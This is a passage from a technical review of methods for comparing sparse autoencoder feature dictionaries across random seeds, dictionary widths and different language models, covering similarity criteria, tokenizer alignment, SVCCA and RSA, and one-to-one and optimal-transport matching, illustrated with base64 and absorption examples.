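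Agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries widened and as more features were active per token, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima where training can settle. Width might make this worse because a wider dictionary can divide the same contexts among its features in more ways. Suppose a word occurs in six equally common contexts. One feature can cover them in only one way, but three features can divide them into pairs in 15 ways. If all 15 give about the same loss, two runs with different seeds will rarely learn the same division.

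Paulo and Belrose judged that absorption is not the main cause of disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds, although EleutherAI's earlier post had suggested it as a cause. Different seeds could let different narrow features take over parts of a broad one, but absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features, while agreement improves under both conditions. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their own dictionaries, although the available measure may not suit the layers they studied.

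The dictionary's design also affects agreement. The dictionaries with 42% and 30% agreement keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more. Previous studies of such dictionaries for GPT-2, with smaller widths, reported that over 90% of features were shared.

### Training text and shared starting points

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) varied the training text and compared dictionaries trained from two seeds on each text. They counted features as shared at the same 0.7 cutoff but used only the decoder directions. For Pythia 2.8B, the two dictionaries shared 29% of features when trained on text the model had generated itself, 23% on text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B, and 13% on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers unlike the model's own training data. They conclude that dictionaries are less stable when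 trained on text unfamiliar to the model. Ordinary web text did not have this drawback in their tests on other models.

Agreement between two dictionaries of the same model also varied greatly. With dictionaries trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, it was 54% for GPT-2 Small, 58% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 39% for Gemma 2B, 22% for Llama 3B and 11% for Llama 8B. These dictionaries were trained on only 100 or 150 million tokens, which may explain part of the drop. But an auditor comparing the smallest Llama with the largest in this set-up would find that 89% of the larger model's features had no counterpart even in a second dictionary of the same model.

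Two dictionaries can also agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect the shared seed helped another group match features across neighboring layers. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report a similar problem with archetypal SAEs, a design proposed for its stability. In related work, they traced that stability to the dictionaries' shared starting point.

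Brzozowski and Chung propose a different remedy, which requires the inner product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal one. Standard training adjusts the two separately. With the constraint, apart from the offsets, the encoder reads the same amount of a feature's direction as the decoder writes. This leaves training with fewer ways to reach a given loss. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features, the average similarity between each feature and its nearest counterpart in a second dictionary was higher than with standard training. The method also left almost no features permanently inactive.

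The researchers tested the method only on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, and they call its performance on larger models an open question. Greater stability would make comparisons less noisy, but it would not show that a dictionary captures the model's own distinctions, because a training method could produce the same arbitrary division every time.

### Small and large models

Leask and colleagues could directly compare directions in their dictionaries because each pair of dictionaries described the same activation space. Different models have different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear map with an offset from a small model's space to a large model's, and another in the opposite direction. Training penalized errors in both maps and any failure to recover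 the original vector after mapping it to the other space and back.

The maps were tested by running the early layers of one model, converting the activations with them, and using the other model's later layers to complete the prediction. The table gives the resulting prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
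| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models still predicted text reasonably well, so the two activation spaces have much in common. But a large model working from a small model's activations never did better than the small model alone. The large model's early layers must supply something that a linear map can't recover from the small one. Since no feature dictionary was involved, this suggests that the models themselves differ. It doesn't show whether the large model has additional concepts, finer versions of the same ones or a different way of arranging them.

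Chen and colleagues then used the maps to transfer whole dictionaries from a small model to a large one. They converted the large model's activations into the small model's space, applied the small model's dictionary and converted the result back. Because both conversions are linear, these steps amount to a new dictionary for the large model. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42 when a dictionary was transferred from Gemma 2B to 9B. One reason is that the transferred dictionary can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has. However, starting further training from a transferred dictionary reduced the computation needed for a good Pythia dictionary by 30 to 50%.

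Using the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues found that structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either well or poorly. To separate the two kinds, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but different content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list fires on both sentences and counts as structural, while a feature for food fires only on the first and counts as semantic. They measured transfer by how closely each feature's estimated effect on the next token matched before and after.

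Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions of larger models may mostly hold increasingly specific semantic directions. If so, some differences in granularity between small and large models would come from the models rather than the dictionaries. But their evidence is indirect. They transferred the small model's features to the large model, which can show whether those features have counterparts there. Finding finer distinctions that exist only in the large model would require starting from the large model's features. They also compared only models of the same family, with the same tokenizer, and measured correlations instead of testing each feature's effect by intervention.

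### Comparing the gap between models with the gap within one

Since dictionaries of the same model disagree, an unmatched feature counts as evidence about the models only if dictionaries of different models disagree more. An auditor can check this by training several dictionaries for each model with independent seeds. Let $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ be dictionaries of the old model and $B_1, B_2, \ldots$ dictionaries of the new one, and let $u(X, Y)$ be the share of features in *Y* that have no counterpart in *X*. The excess for the new model is

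$$\text{excess} = \text{mean}\;u(A_i, B_j) \;-\; \text{mean}\;u(B_i, B_j), \quad i \neq j \text{ in the second mean}$$

The second term is the baseline, the share of the new model's features that another dictionary of the new model would also miss. If 65% of the new model's features are missing from the old model's dictionaries and 58% are missing from its own other dictionaries, the excess is seven percentage points. Searching for features that the new model has lost requires the corresponding baseline from the old model, because agreement among a model's own dictionaries differs so much from model to model.

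This test is weak when dictionaries are unstable. Cho and colleagues found 11% agreement for Llama 8B, which makes the baseline disagreement 89%, so the excess could be at most 11 points. A low excess would then be weak evidence that the models are similar.

The excess is also an average, so it doesn't identify which features are new. For a single feature, the auditor needs to check that it recurs across the new model's dictionaries and is absent from all of the old model's. Absence alone isn't enough, however many old-model dictionaries the auditor trains, because about a third of the features in the Pythia experiment appeared in only one dictionary out of nine. But requiring recurrence will discard some real features that are unstable, possibly including the Supreme Court feature.

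The comparison also has to cover several dictionary widths. Suppose the old model has one base64 feature at a width of 16,384 and the new model has three. If the old model's feature splits into the same three at 32,768, the first result reflected the width of the dictionary. If it doesn't split at any width tested, that is stronger evidence of a difference between the models, but still not conclusive. A dictionary gains most by splitting concepts that are common or strongly represented, so the old model might represent the distinction too weakly for its dictionary to separate. A linear probe trained to tell encoded text from other base64 could test for that distinction directly in the old model's activations.

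The auditor also has to train both models' dictionaries with the same text, sparsity and length of training, and match features the same way within a model as between models. A map like the one Chen and colleagues trained adds error only to the comparison between models. When they mapped Gemma 9B's activations into the 2B model's space and back, the prediction loss rose by 13%. Comparing when features fire on the same text avoids this problem because it needs no map. The whole design takes a lot of compute, though, because three seeds at three widths for two models require 18 dictionaries.

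### Neurons as units with no width to choose

If researchers could interpret a model's neurons directly, they could avoid much of this work. A model's neurons are fixed once its training ends, so there is no dictionary width, sparsity or seed to choose. Cammarata argues that researchers should study networks through their neurons instead of first training a second model to untangle them. Shone and Dunlap found a low rate of mixing, and Arora and colleagues found sparse neuron circuits. Both findings support this view.

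*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92% of activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

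Neurons are especially convenient for comparing a model with a further-trained version of it, because each neuron keeps its position. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared such models neuron by neuron and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors. Features were easy to pair in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* for the same reason, but comparing neurons doesn't require training a dictionary.

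Separately trained models offer no such pairing, and they may not have the same number of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the same test, the Qwen model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, instead of 8%, once the count includes an always-on expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

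Having more active neurons doesn't prove that a model's concepts are finer. But in Cammarata's image networks, one car neuron in a small version corresponded to many in a larger one, so the difference in granularity does lie in the networks. An auditor would still have to match one neuron to several and decide whether the larger network had gained a concept or only divided an old one. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron can appear to have one meaning or several depending on what counts as a single concept.

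Using neurons also doesn't entirely remove the effect of chance. Two models that differ only in their starting weights can develop different neurons, so the equivalent of training a second dictionary would be retraining the whole model, which few auditors could do. Some information is also spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

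Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models probably don't use superposition in their neurons but do use something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater. If so, neurons could replace dictionaries in the MLP layers, but comparisons of the residual stream, including the GPT-2 comparisons by Leask and colleagues, would still depend on a learned dictionary and its width.

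## What it means for two features to be the same

Comparing dictionaries also requires a rule for when two features match. Most of the comparisons described so far counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was above some cutoff. But features can also be compared by when they fire, how they affect the model's output, or how a person would describe them, and two features can match by one of these criteria but not by another.

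### Direction, activation, effect and description

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a similarity score for each of the first three criteria. Take feature *i* from one dictionary and feature *k* from another, both trained at the same place in the same model, with directions of length one. The similarity of their directions is the cosine already used above:

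$$s_{\text{dir}}(i,k) = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_k$$

Activation similarity measures whether the two features fire on the same inputs and with proportional strength. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs, it is

$$s_{\text{act}}(i,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Activations are never negative, so this score runs from 0, for features that never fire together, to 1, for features whose activations are always proportional. Other studies use the Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each feature's average activation. The two measures are nearly equal for features that fire rarely, but can differ a lot for features that fire often. If two unrelated features each fire on a random half of all tokens, always at the same strength, their activation similarity is 0.5 and their correlation is 0.

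Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when each feature's contribution is removed. Let *F* stand for the rest of the model, from this layer to its output, such as the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Removing feature *i* changes the output by

$$\mathbf{e}_i(\mathbf{x}) = F\big(\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\big) - F(\mathbf{x})$$

and the causal similarity of the two features is

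$$s_{\text{caus}}(i,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{e}_i\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{e}_k\|^2}}$$

This score is 1 if the two removals always change the output in the same way, up to a constant factor, and −1 if they always change it in opposite ways.

Suvorikova and colleagues leave out agreement between feature descriptions, which has no comparable formula. A person or a language model can judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing. A stricter test is whether the description of one feature predicts the activations of the other.

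### How the criteria can disagree

A feature's direction and its activation pattern do not constrain each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples in which the features reconstruct the activations exactly.

In one case, every activation vector points along a single direction **g** and only its strength varies. One feature fires when the strength is at most 2, and the other when it is above 2. Both have the direction **g**, so their direction similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. In the other case, every activation vector contains two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, and each feature represents one of them. The features always fire together at the same strength, so their activation similarity is 1 and their direction similarity is 0. For example, if base64 appeared in a body of text only inside email attachments,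 a feature for base64 and a feature for attached files might fire on the same tokens while pointing in unrelated directions.

Causal similarity depends on both properties. Suppose that the rest of the model responds to small changes like a fixed matrix *J*. Removing feature *i* then changes the output by $-f_i J\mathbf{d}_i$, and causal similarity splits into two factors:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(i,k) = s_{\text{act}}(i,k)\times\cos(J\mathbf{d}_i,\,J\mathbf{d}_k)$$

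The cosine factor in causal similarity never exceeds 1, so causal similarity can't be larger in size than activation similarity. Two features that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0, even if each changes the output in the same way when it fires. An auditor who wants to know only whether two features do the same thing should therefore look at the cosine factor alone.

That cosine can differ sharply from the cosine between the original directions, because the later layers may be insensitive to some directions and amplify others. Two perpendicular directions can have identical effects if *J* maps both to the same vector, and two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. For example, suppose two features point along **u** + 0.1**v** and **u** − 0.1**v**, where **u** and **v** are perpendicular unit vectors. Their direction similarity is 0.98, well above the usual cutoff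 of 0.7. But if the later layers respond only to **v**, removing one feature pushes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other.

These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often real features behave like this. The factorization is also an approximation, because in a real model *J* changes from input to input. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a similar bound when *J* varies, using a version of activation similarity that gives more weight to inputs where the output responds strongly. Removing a strongly active feature may also be too large a change for any linear approximation to describe well.

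### Which criteria survive when the models differ

Two separately trained models have separate activation spaces, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is meaningless, even if the spaces have the same number of dimensions. If all of a layer's activations were rotated and the weights applied to them were adjusted to compensate, the features' directions would change without affecting the model's behavior.

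Comparing directions therefore requires a learned map between the spaces, such as the ones Chen and colleagues trained, and some pairs of models don't seem to have a good one. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected five language models to a common space. They chose the models by fitting a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B, then testing how often the mapped activation for a piece of text was closest to Llama's activation for the same text, out of 4,096 possibilities. This happened at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for the others.

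Even a map that passes this test can lose information. The common space had 3,072 dimensions, while OLMo-2-7B, one of the five models, had 4,096. Mapping OLMo's normalized activations into the common space and back preserved only 77% of their variance, compared with about 99% for each of the other four models. A feature whose direction lies mostly in the lost part would appear to have no counterpart.

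Activation similarity needs no map between the models, since an auditor can compare activations on the same text. Causal similarity also works across models if their outputs are comparable. If both models score the same set of next tokens, their output changes are vectors in the same space. The factorization and the bound still hold, with each direction multiplied by its own model's matrix. If the vocabularies differ, the auditor has to choose an output that both models have, such as the probability of refusing a request.

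Descriptions are the easiest to carry from one model to another but the least precise, as the low score of the "legal terms" description showed. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tried pairing features across models by meaning alone. This method worked well in some examples but not consistently.

A single description can fit a feature in more than one model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models together, wrote a single description for each feature and tested it against the feature's activations in each model. After they discarded descriptions that did not clearly identify their feature, the rest scored about as well as descriptions written for single-model dictionaries. This result covers only the clearest descriptions in a dictionary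 designed to be shared, so it may not extend to features from separate dictionaries that an auditor pairs afterwards.

### Different tokenizers

Comparing activations on the same text is simple only if both models split it into the same tokens, because a correlation requires two lists of equal length whose entries correspond. If one model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", the first produces three activations per feature and the second produces two.

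Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing models only where a token ends in every model. Ognev and colleagues extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure from two models to more than two. It moves through all the token sequences in parallel, repeatedly adding a token to the shortest stretch of text until all the stretches match. In the example, it starts with "un" and "unbeliev", then adds "believ" to the first so that both read "unbeliev". It then compares the models' activations at the last token of each stretch.

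Either method ignores feature activations at tokens that end in the middle of a stretch. Here, the comparison would miss a feature that fires on the prefix "un" in the first model, because it uses that model's activations only at "believ" and "able". This matters most for features that respond to single tokens or fragments of words.

Tokenizers can also cause real differences in what models learn. The digit feature for base64 made another digit less likely because of how that model's tokenizer merges digits. A model whose tokenizer splits every number into single digits would have no such pattern to learn. If its dictionary had no matching feature, the mismatch would come from the tokenizer, not from anything the model had learned about encoded data.

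### Best-partner correlation between Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), an early test of the activation criterion, avoided the tokenizer problem by comparing two models with the same tokenizer. Pythia-160M is a transformer, while Mamba-130M carries a running state from one token to the next instead of using attention. Both were trained on the Pile. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the activations after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24.

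They ran both models on one million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they calculated its Pearson correlation with every Mamba feature and kept the highest:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\,\mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\,f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

To interpret the result, they repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from a different seed and in a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia model.

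| Where the search for partners took place | Average best-partner correlation |
|---|---|
| Second dictionaries for the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba, and matching features were usually at about the same relative depth in the two models. The same search among neurons found almost no similarity.

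Changing the architecture lowered the average score by only 0.02. Mamba's score falls 0.26 short of a perfect match, but two sets of dictionaries for the same model already fall 0.19 short, so most of the measured disagreement comes from the dictionaries. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, however, because its 24 layers offered twice as many possible matches as Pythia's 12.

The average also combines very different cases. Wang and colleagues read through the pairs and found that those with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 with their best partners, which often shared their theme but activated more strongly on different examples. Most features whose best correlation was below about 0.2 were uninterpretable. GPT-4o's complexity ratings supported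 this pattern.

Mid-range correlations are hard to interpret when features differ in granularity. A correlation of 0.58 might mean that two models represent the same complex concept with different strengths, or that one feature covers a third of a broader feature's inputs. And because many features can be matched to the same partner, three narrow features could all be matched to one broad feature, and the split would not be visible in the average correlation.

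### Similarity of whole feature spaces

Lan and colleagues asked whether features that fire together in two models are also arranged in the same way, so that two features close to each other in one model have partners close to each other in the other. They too used models with a shared tokenizer. They paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most, then compared the geometry of the paired directions using two measures that don't require the models to share a coordinate system.

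Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions and finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate best across the two sets. The score is the average of the top correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between each pair of features within each model, then checks whether the distances fall in a similar order in both models. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues paired the same features at random.

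Middle layers were the most similar. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was much lower at 0.195, though random pairs scored 0.0004. Groups of features with related meanings also tended to match. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs of features for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 when shuffled, but in two Gemma models, features for countries did not score significantly above the shuffled pairs. In a further check, dictionaries for a Pythia model with random weights had little in common with those for the trained model.

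These scores describe only the feature pairs that remained after filtering, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues removed features that fired mainly on punctuation or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features were matched to the same partner. They reasoned that these many-to-one pairs add noise because they map a region of one space to a single point in the other. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing them raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. But feature splitting also produces many-to-one pairs. Three base64 features with one shared partner would lose some or all of their pairings before any score was calculated, so two dictionaries can score highly even if they differ greatly in granularity. Lan and colleagues saw no clear trend when they varied dictionary width, and they did not test for splitting or absorption.

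*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that store *n* features in a smaller number of neurons, *m*. It shows that RSA on the neurons' activations depends on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has. If two networks store the same features in unrelated random arrangements, their expected score is roughly *m*/*n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. Two networks with the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons would score only about 0.1. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more. Lan and colleagues applied RSA to feature directions instead of neurons, but the distances between directions are also part of a network's arrangement. Their low RSA scores therefore don't show that the models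 lack common features.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing models by their features' activations. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, did this for 24 text, image and language models. They found the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest overall correlation, then repeated the search after shuffling the inputs to one model. The overall correlation was thousands of standard deviations higher for the real pairings than for the shuffled ones. That rules out chance as an explanation, but many features could still lack a good partner.

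Ognev and colleagues compared features in a dictionary shared across models with features from separate dictionaries that were paired afterwards. The shared features' activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly, even though each separate feature could be paired with its best match. The models therefore seem to have more in common than pairing separate dictionaries shows. However, part of the gain may come from the shared dictionary's training, which rewarded agreement between the models.

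### The base64 features under each criterion

Suvorikova and colleagues describe an idealized split in which the narrow features have the same direction as the broad feature, and each of the broad feature's inputs activates only one of them. The activation similarity between the broad feature and a narrow one is then the square root of the narrow one's share of the broad feature's squared activation. If the three base64 features have equal shares, each has a similarity of √(1/3), or about 0.58, as before.

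The table shows the results of applying the four criteria to this case and to simple versions of composition and absorption. Causal similarity is the product of the two columns before it, assuming that the later layers preserve the angles between directions. The absorption figures are for a case where the "short" feature has absorbed 5% of the squared activation of "starts with S", and the two concepts are equally strong in "short".

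| Features compared | Direction | Activation | Effect | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "base64" and "letters in base64" | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | narrower |
| "letters in base64" and "digits in base64" | 1 | 0 | 0 | different |
| "blue" and "blue square" | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.41 | narrower |
| "starts with S", without and with absorption | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | same |
| "short", without and with absorption | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | same |

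With a cutoff of 0.7, a tool that compares directions would match all three narrow base64 features to the broad one and report nothing new. Given the same models and dictionaries, a tool that compares activations would match none of them and report three new features and one lost feature.

The real features have directions that are close but not identical, and the digit feature has its own effect on the next token. A feature's description depends on how carefully someone has examined it. If Bricken and colleagues had looked less carefully, they could easily have labeled the ASCII feature "base64", and comparing the descriptions would have given an exact match.

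Comparing features' directions as well as their activations can reveal differences that activations alone would miss. "Letters in base64" and "blue square" have the same activation similarity to their broad counterparts, but only the letter feature also shares its counterpart's direction, which suggests splitting rather than composition. The two "short" features fire identically but have different directions, because one of them also carries information about the first letter.

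The result also depends on the text sampled. If the broad feature split equally into two, each half would score 0.71 on activation and just pass the cutoff. If it split into three with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the scores would be 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32, and only the largest part would match. If base64 letters accounted for 90% of the squared activation in an auditor's sample, the letter feature would score 0.95, and the auditor might mistake it for the old base64 feature, unchanged.

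## Matching one feature to several

Suppose the base64 features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII carry 50%, 30% and 20% of the broad base64 feature's activation energy (its average squared activation). These shares are invented. The split is again ideal, so each narrow feature's activation similarity to the broad one is the square root of its share: 0.71 for letters, 0.55 for digits and 0.45 for encoded ASCII. The conclusion an auditor draws from these similarities depends on the matching rule.

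### Nearest partners and one-to-one assignment

The simplest rule pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart. The broad feature's closest match is the letter feature, with a similarity of 0.71. With a cutoff of 0.7, an auditor would keep that pair and report the digit and ASCII features as new. If the auditor then looked for features that the new dictionary had lost, they would find none.

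The nearest partner can also depend on which text is sampled. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, proved that under their distance measure, a sample yields the correct partner if the best candidate is closer than the runner-up by more than twice the estimation error. If letters and digits each carried 40% of the energy, neither would have that margin, and the choice of sample would determine which one counted as the successor to the base64 feature.

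One-to-one assignment gives each feature at most one partner and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Researchers usually compute it with the Hungarian algorithm, which Paulo and Belrose used to compare dictionaries trained with different random seeds. Suppose old feature A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with new features X and Y, while old feature B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Taking the best pair first matches A to X and B to Y, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm matches A to Y and B to X, for a total of 1.6.

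One-to-one assignment works well if the second dictionary contains the same features in a different order. In the base64 split, however, the broad feature can be matched with only one of the three narrower features, and Paulo and Belrose call the two left over orphans. If the dictionaries have equal widths, the algorithm still gives each orphan a partner, even if the match is poor. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) used one-to-one assignment to follow features through the layers of Gemma 2. Between layers 19 and 20, pairs with close weights tended to have similar meanings, but the pairs furthest apart were features that had no similar partner. One-to-one assignment therefore also needs a cutoff to reject poor matches.

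Paulo and Belrose found that the choice between these two rules hardly matters when dictionaries differ only in their seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 such dictionaries for GPT-2 and found that 97.8% of the features matched by either rule were matched by both. But when dictionaries have equal width and are trained in the same way, there are probably few cases where several narrow features in one compete to match the same broad feature in the other. The result therefore doesn't justify one-to-one assignment for dictionaries that differ in granularity.

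*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses an even stricter rule, counting a pair only if its similarity exceeds 0.7 and neither feature has another partner above that cutoff. In an ideal split, all the narrow features have the same direction as the broad one, so comparing directions under this rule would discard all three base64 pairs. The broad feature would then appear lost, and the three narrow ones would appear new. A high score is good evidence that two dictionaries agree, but a low score could come from splitting alone.

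### Groups linked by a cutoff

An auditor can also link every pair of features whose similarity is above a cutoff and treat each connected set as a group, as Leask and colleagues did when they swapped features between dictionaries. This puts all four base64 features in one group if the auditor compares directions, but if the auditor compares activations, the digit and ASCII features again fall below 0.7.

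A narrow feature passes an activation cutoff of *t* only if its share of the broad feature's energy is at least *t*². A cutoff of 0.7 requires a share of at least 49%, so at most two parts of any split can pass. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 admits parts with shares as small as 16%, which recovers the whole base64 group but also links features that overlap only loosely.

Links can also join too many features. In the example of colored shapes, "blue" has a direction similarity of 0.71 with "blue square", which has the same similarity with "square", which links to "red square". Following these links puts all six simple features and all nine joint ones into a single group. The simple features carry the same information as the joint ones, but the group no longer shows that "blue square" is unrelated to "red". It also doesn't record proportions, so a feature that split 50/30/20 looks the same as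 one that split 34/33/33.

### Transport plans

Optimal transport also specifies how much of each feature to match with each feature in the other dictionary. The classic problem is to move goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. When Suvorikova and colleagues apply it to dictionaries, the warehouses are the features of one dictionary, the shops are the features of the other, and the goods are activation energy.

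A transport plan is a table in which the entry $P_{jk}$ gives the amount of energy that goes from feature *j* to feature *k*. Each row must add up to the energy of its feature in the first dictionary, and each column to the energy of its feature in the second. These required totals are the plan's marginals. Suvorikova and colleagues set them by energy weights, which express each feature's energy as a share of its dictionary's total:

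$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}{\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}[f_\ell^2]}$$

The weights $b_k$ for the second dictionary have the same form. Moving one unit of energy from *j* to *k* costs

$$c_{jk} = 2\,\big(1 - s_{\text{act}}(j,k)\big)$$

which is 0 if the two features' activations are always proportional and 2 if they never fire together. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest total cost, $\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk}$.

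For the base64 features alone, the broad feature has a weight of 1 and the narrow ones have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The only plan that meets these totals allocates 50% of the broad feature's energy to letters, 30% to digits and 20% to encoded ASCII.

| Narrow feature | Energy received | Similarity | Cost per unit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.293 |
| Digits | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.271 |
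| Encoded ASCII | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 0.221 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.785 |

The total cost is about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 2, although nothing is missing from the new dictionary. The three narrow features' activations sum to the broad feature's activation on every input, so comparing that sum with the broad feature gives a similarity of 1 and a cost of 0. The plan matches the broad feature to the right group, but its cost compares features two at a time, so each narrow feature incurs a cost for the inputs that the others cover.

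The transport cost rises with the number of parts a feature splits into. For *n* equal parts it is 2(1 − 1/√*n*), which gives 0.59 for two parts, 1.37 for ten and 1.80 for a hundred. An auditor who relied on the total cost could conclude that a new model differs greatly from the old one when its dictionary is merely wider. Any group of features that a transport plan proposes therefore has to be tested as a group.

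The percentages also don't show that the features correspond. With only one broad feature, the marginals would force the same 50/30/20 allocation even if the three narrow features had nothing to do with base64, though the transport cost would then be 2. Allocations become informative when many features compete for the same energy. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that if several broad features never fire together and each splits into its own parts, the optimal plan connects every part only to the feature it came from. This also holds for successive splits. If letters later split into capitals and lowercase, multiplying the shares from the two steps gives the same allocation as comparing the first dictionary directly with the last.

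### Absorption in a transport plan

A transport plan can also show absorption. Suppose an old dictionary has separate features for "starts with S" and "short", and a new one has absorbed the letter information into its "short" feature. As before, "short" accounts for 5% of the energy of "starts with S", and the two concepts are equally strong in that word. Taking the energy of the old "starts with S" feature as 1, the cheapest plan is:

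| | New "starts with S" | New "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old "starts with S" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Old "short" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

The first row shows that 5% of the old "starts with S" feature has moved to the new "short" feature. The second column shows that this accounts for half of the new "short" feature's energy. Comparing only the activations of the two "short" features would not have revealed this, because those activations match perfectly.

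The total cost of absorption is about 0.12, less than a sixth of the cost of the base64 split, because absorption affects only a small part of the broad feature. The costs differ even though neither change loses any information.

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that the transported fraction equals the absorbed share, but only for these four features in isolation and when the two concepts always occur in the same proportion where they overlap. The result also depends on comparing features by activation. In their counterexample, which uses causal similarity instead, the broad concept raises an output, the narrow concept lowers it, and the merged feature raises it. The optimal transport plan then sends as little as possible of the old narrow feature to the feature that replaced it, so the fraction no longer measures absorption.

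### Experiments on dictionaries of one model

In November 2026, Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to 35 dictionaries. They started with TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, and trained five dictionaries of 64 features that differed only in their seeds. They compared all ten pairs on 768 passages with words for animals and another 768 with words for family members.

The matching rules gave very different results for the same dictionaries. About 1% of features had a partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 when compared by direction, and about 30% did when compared by activation. One-to-one assignment gave an average activation similarity of 0.57, and pairing each feature with its nearest partner gave 0.62. The plain transport cost with energy weights was about 0.70, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.65. That is lower than the cost of the harmless base64 split,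 so the total cost cannot show whether the dictionaries contain different information or only divide it differently.

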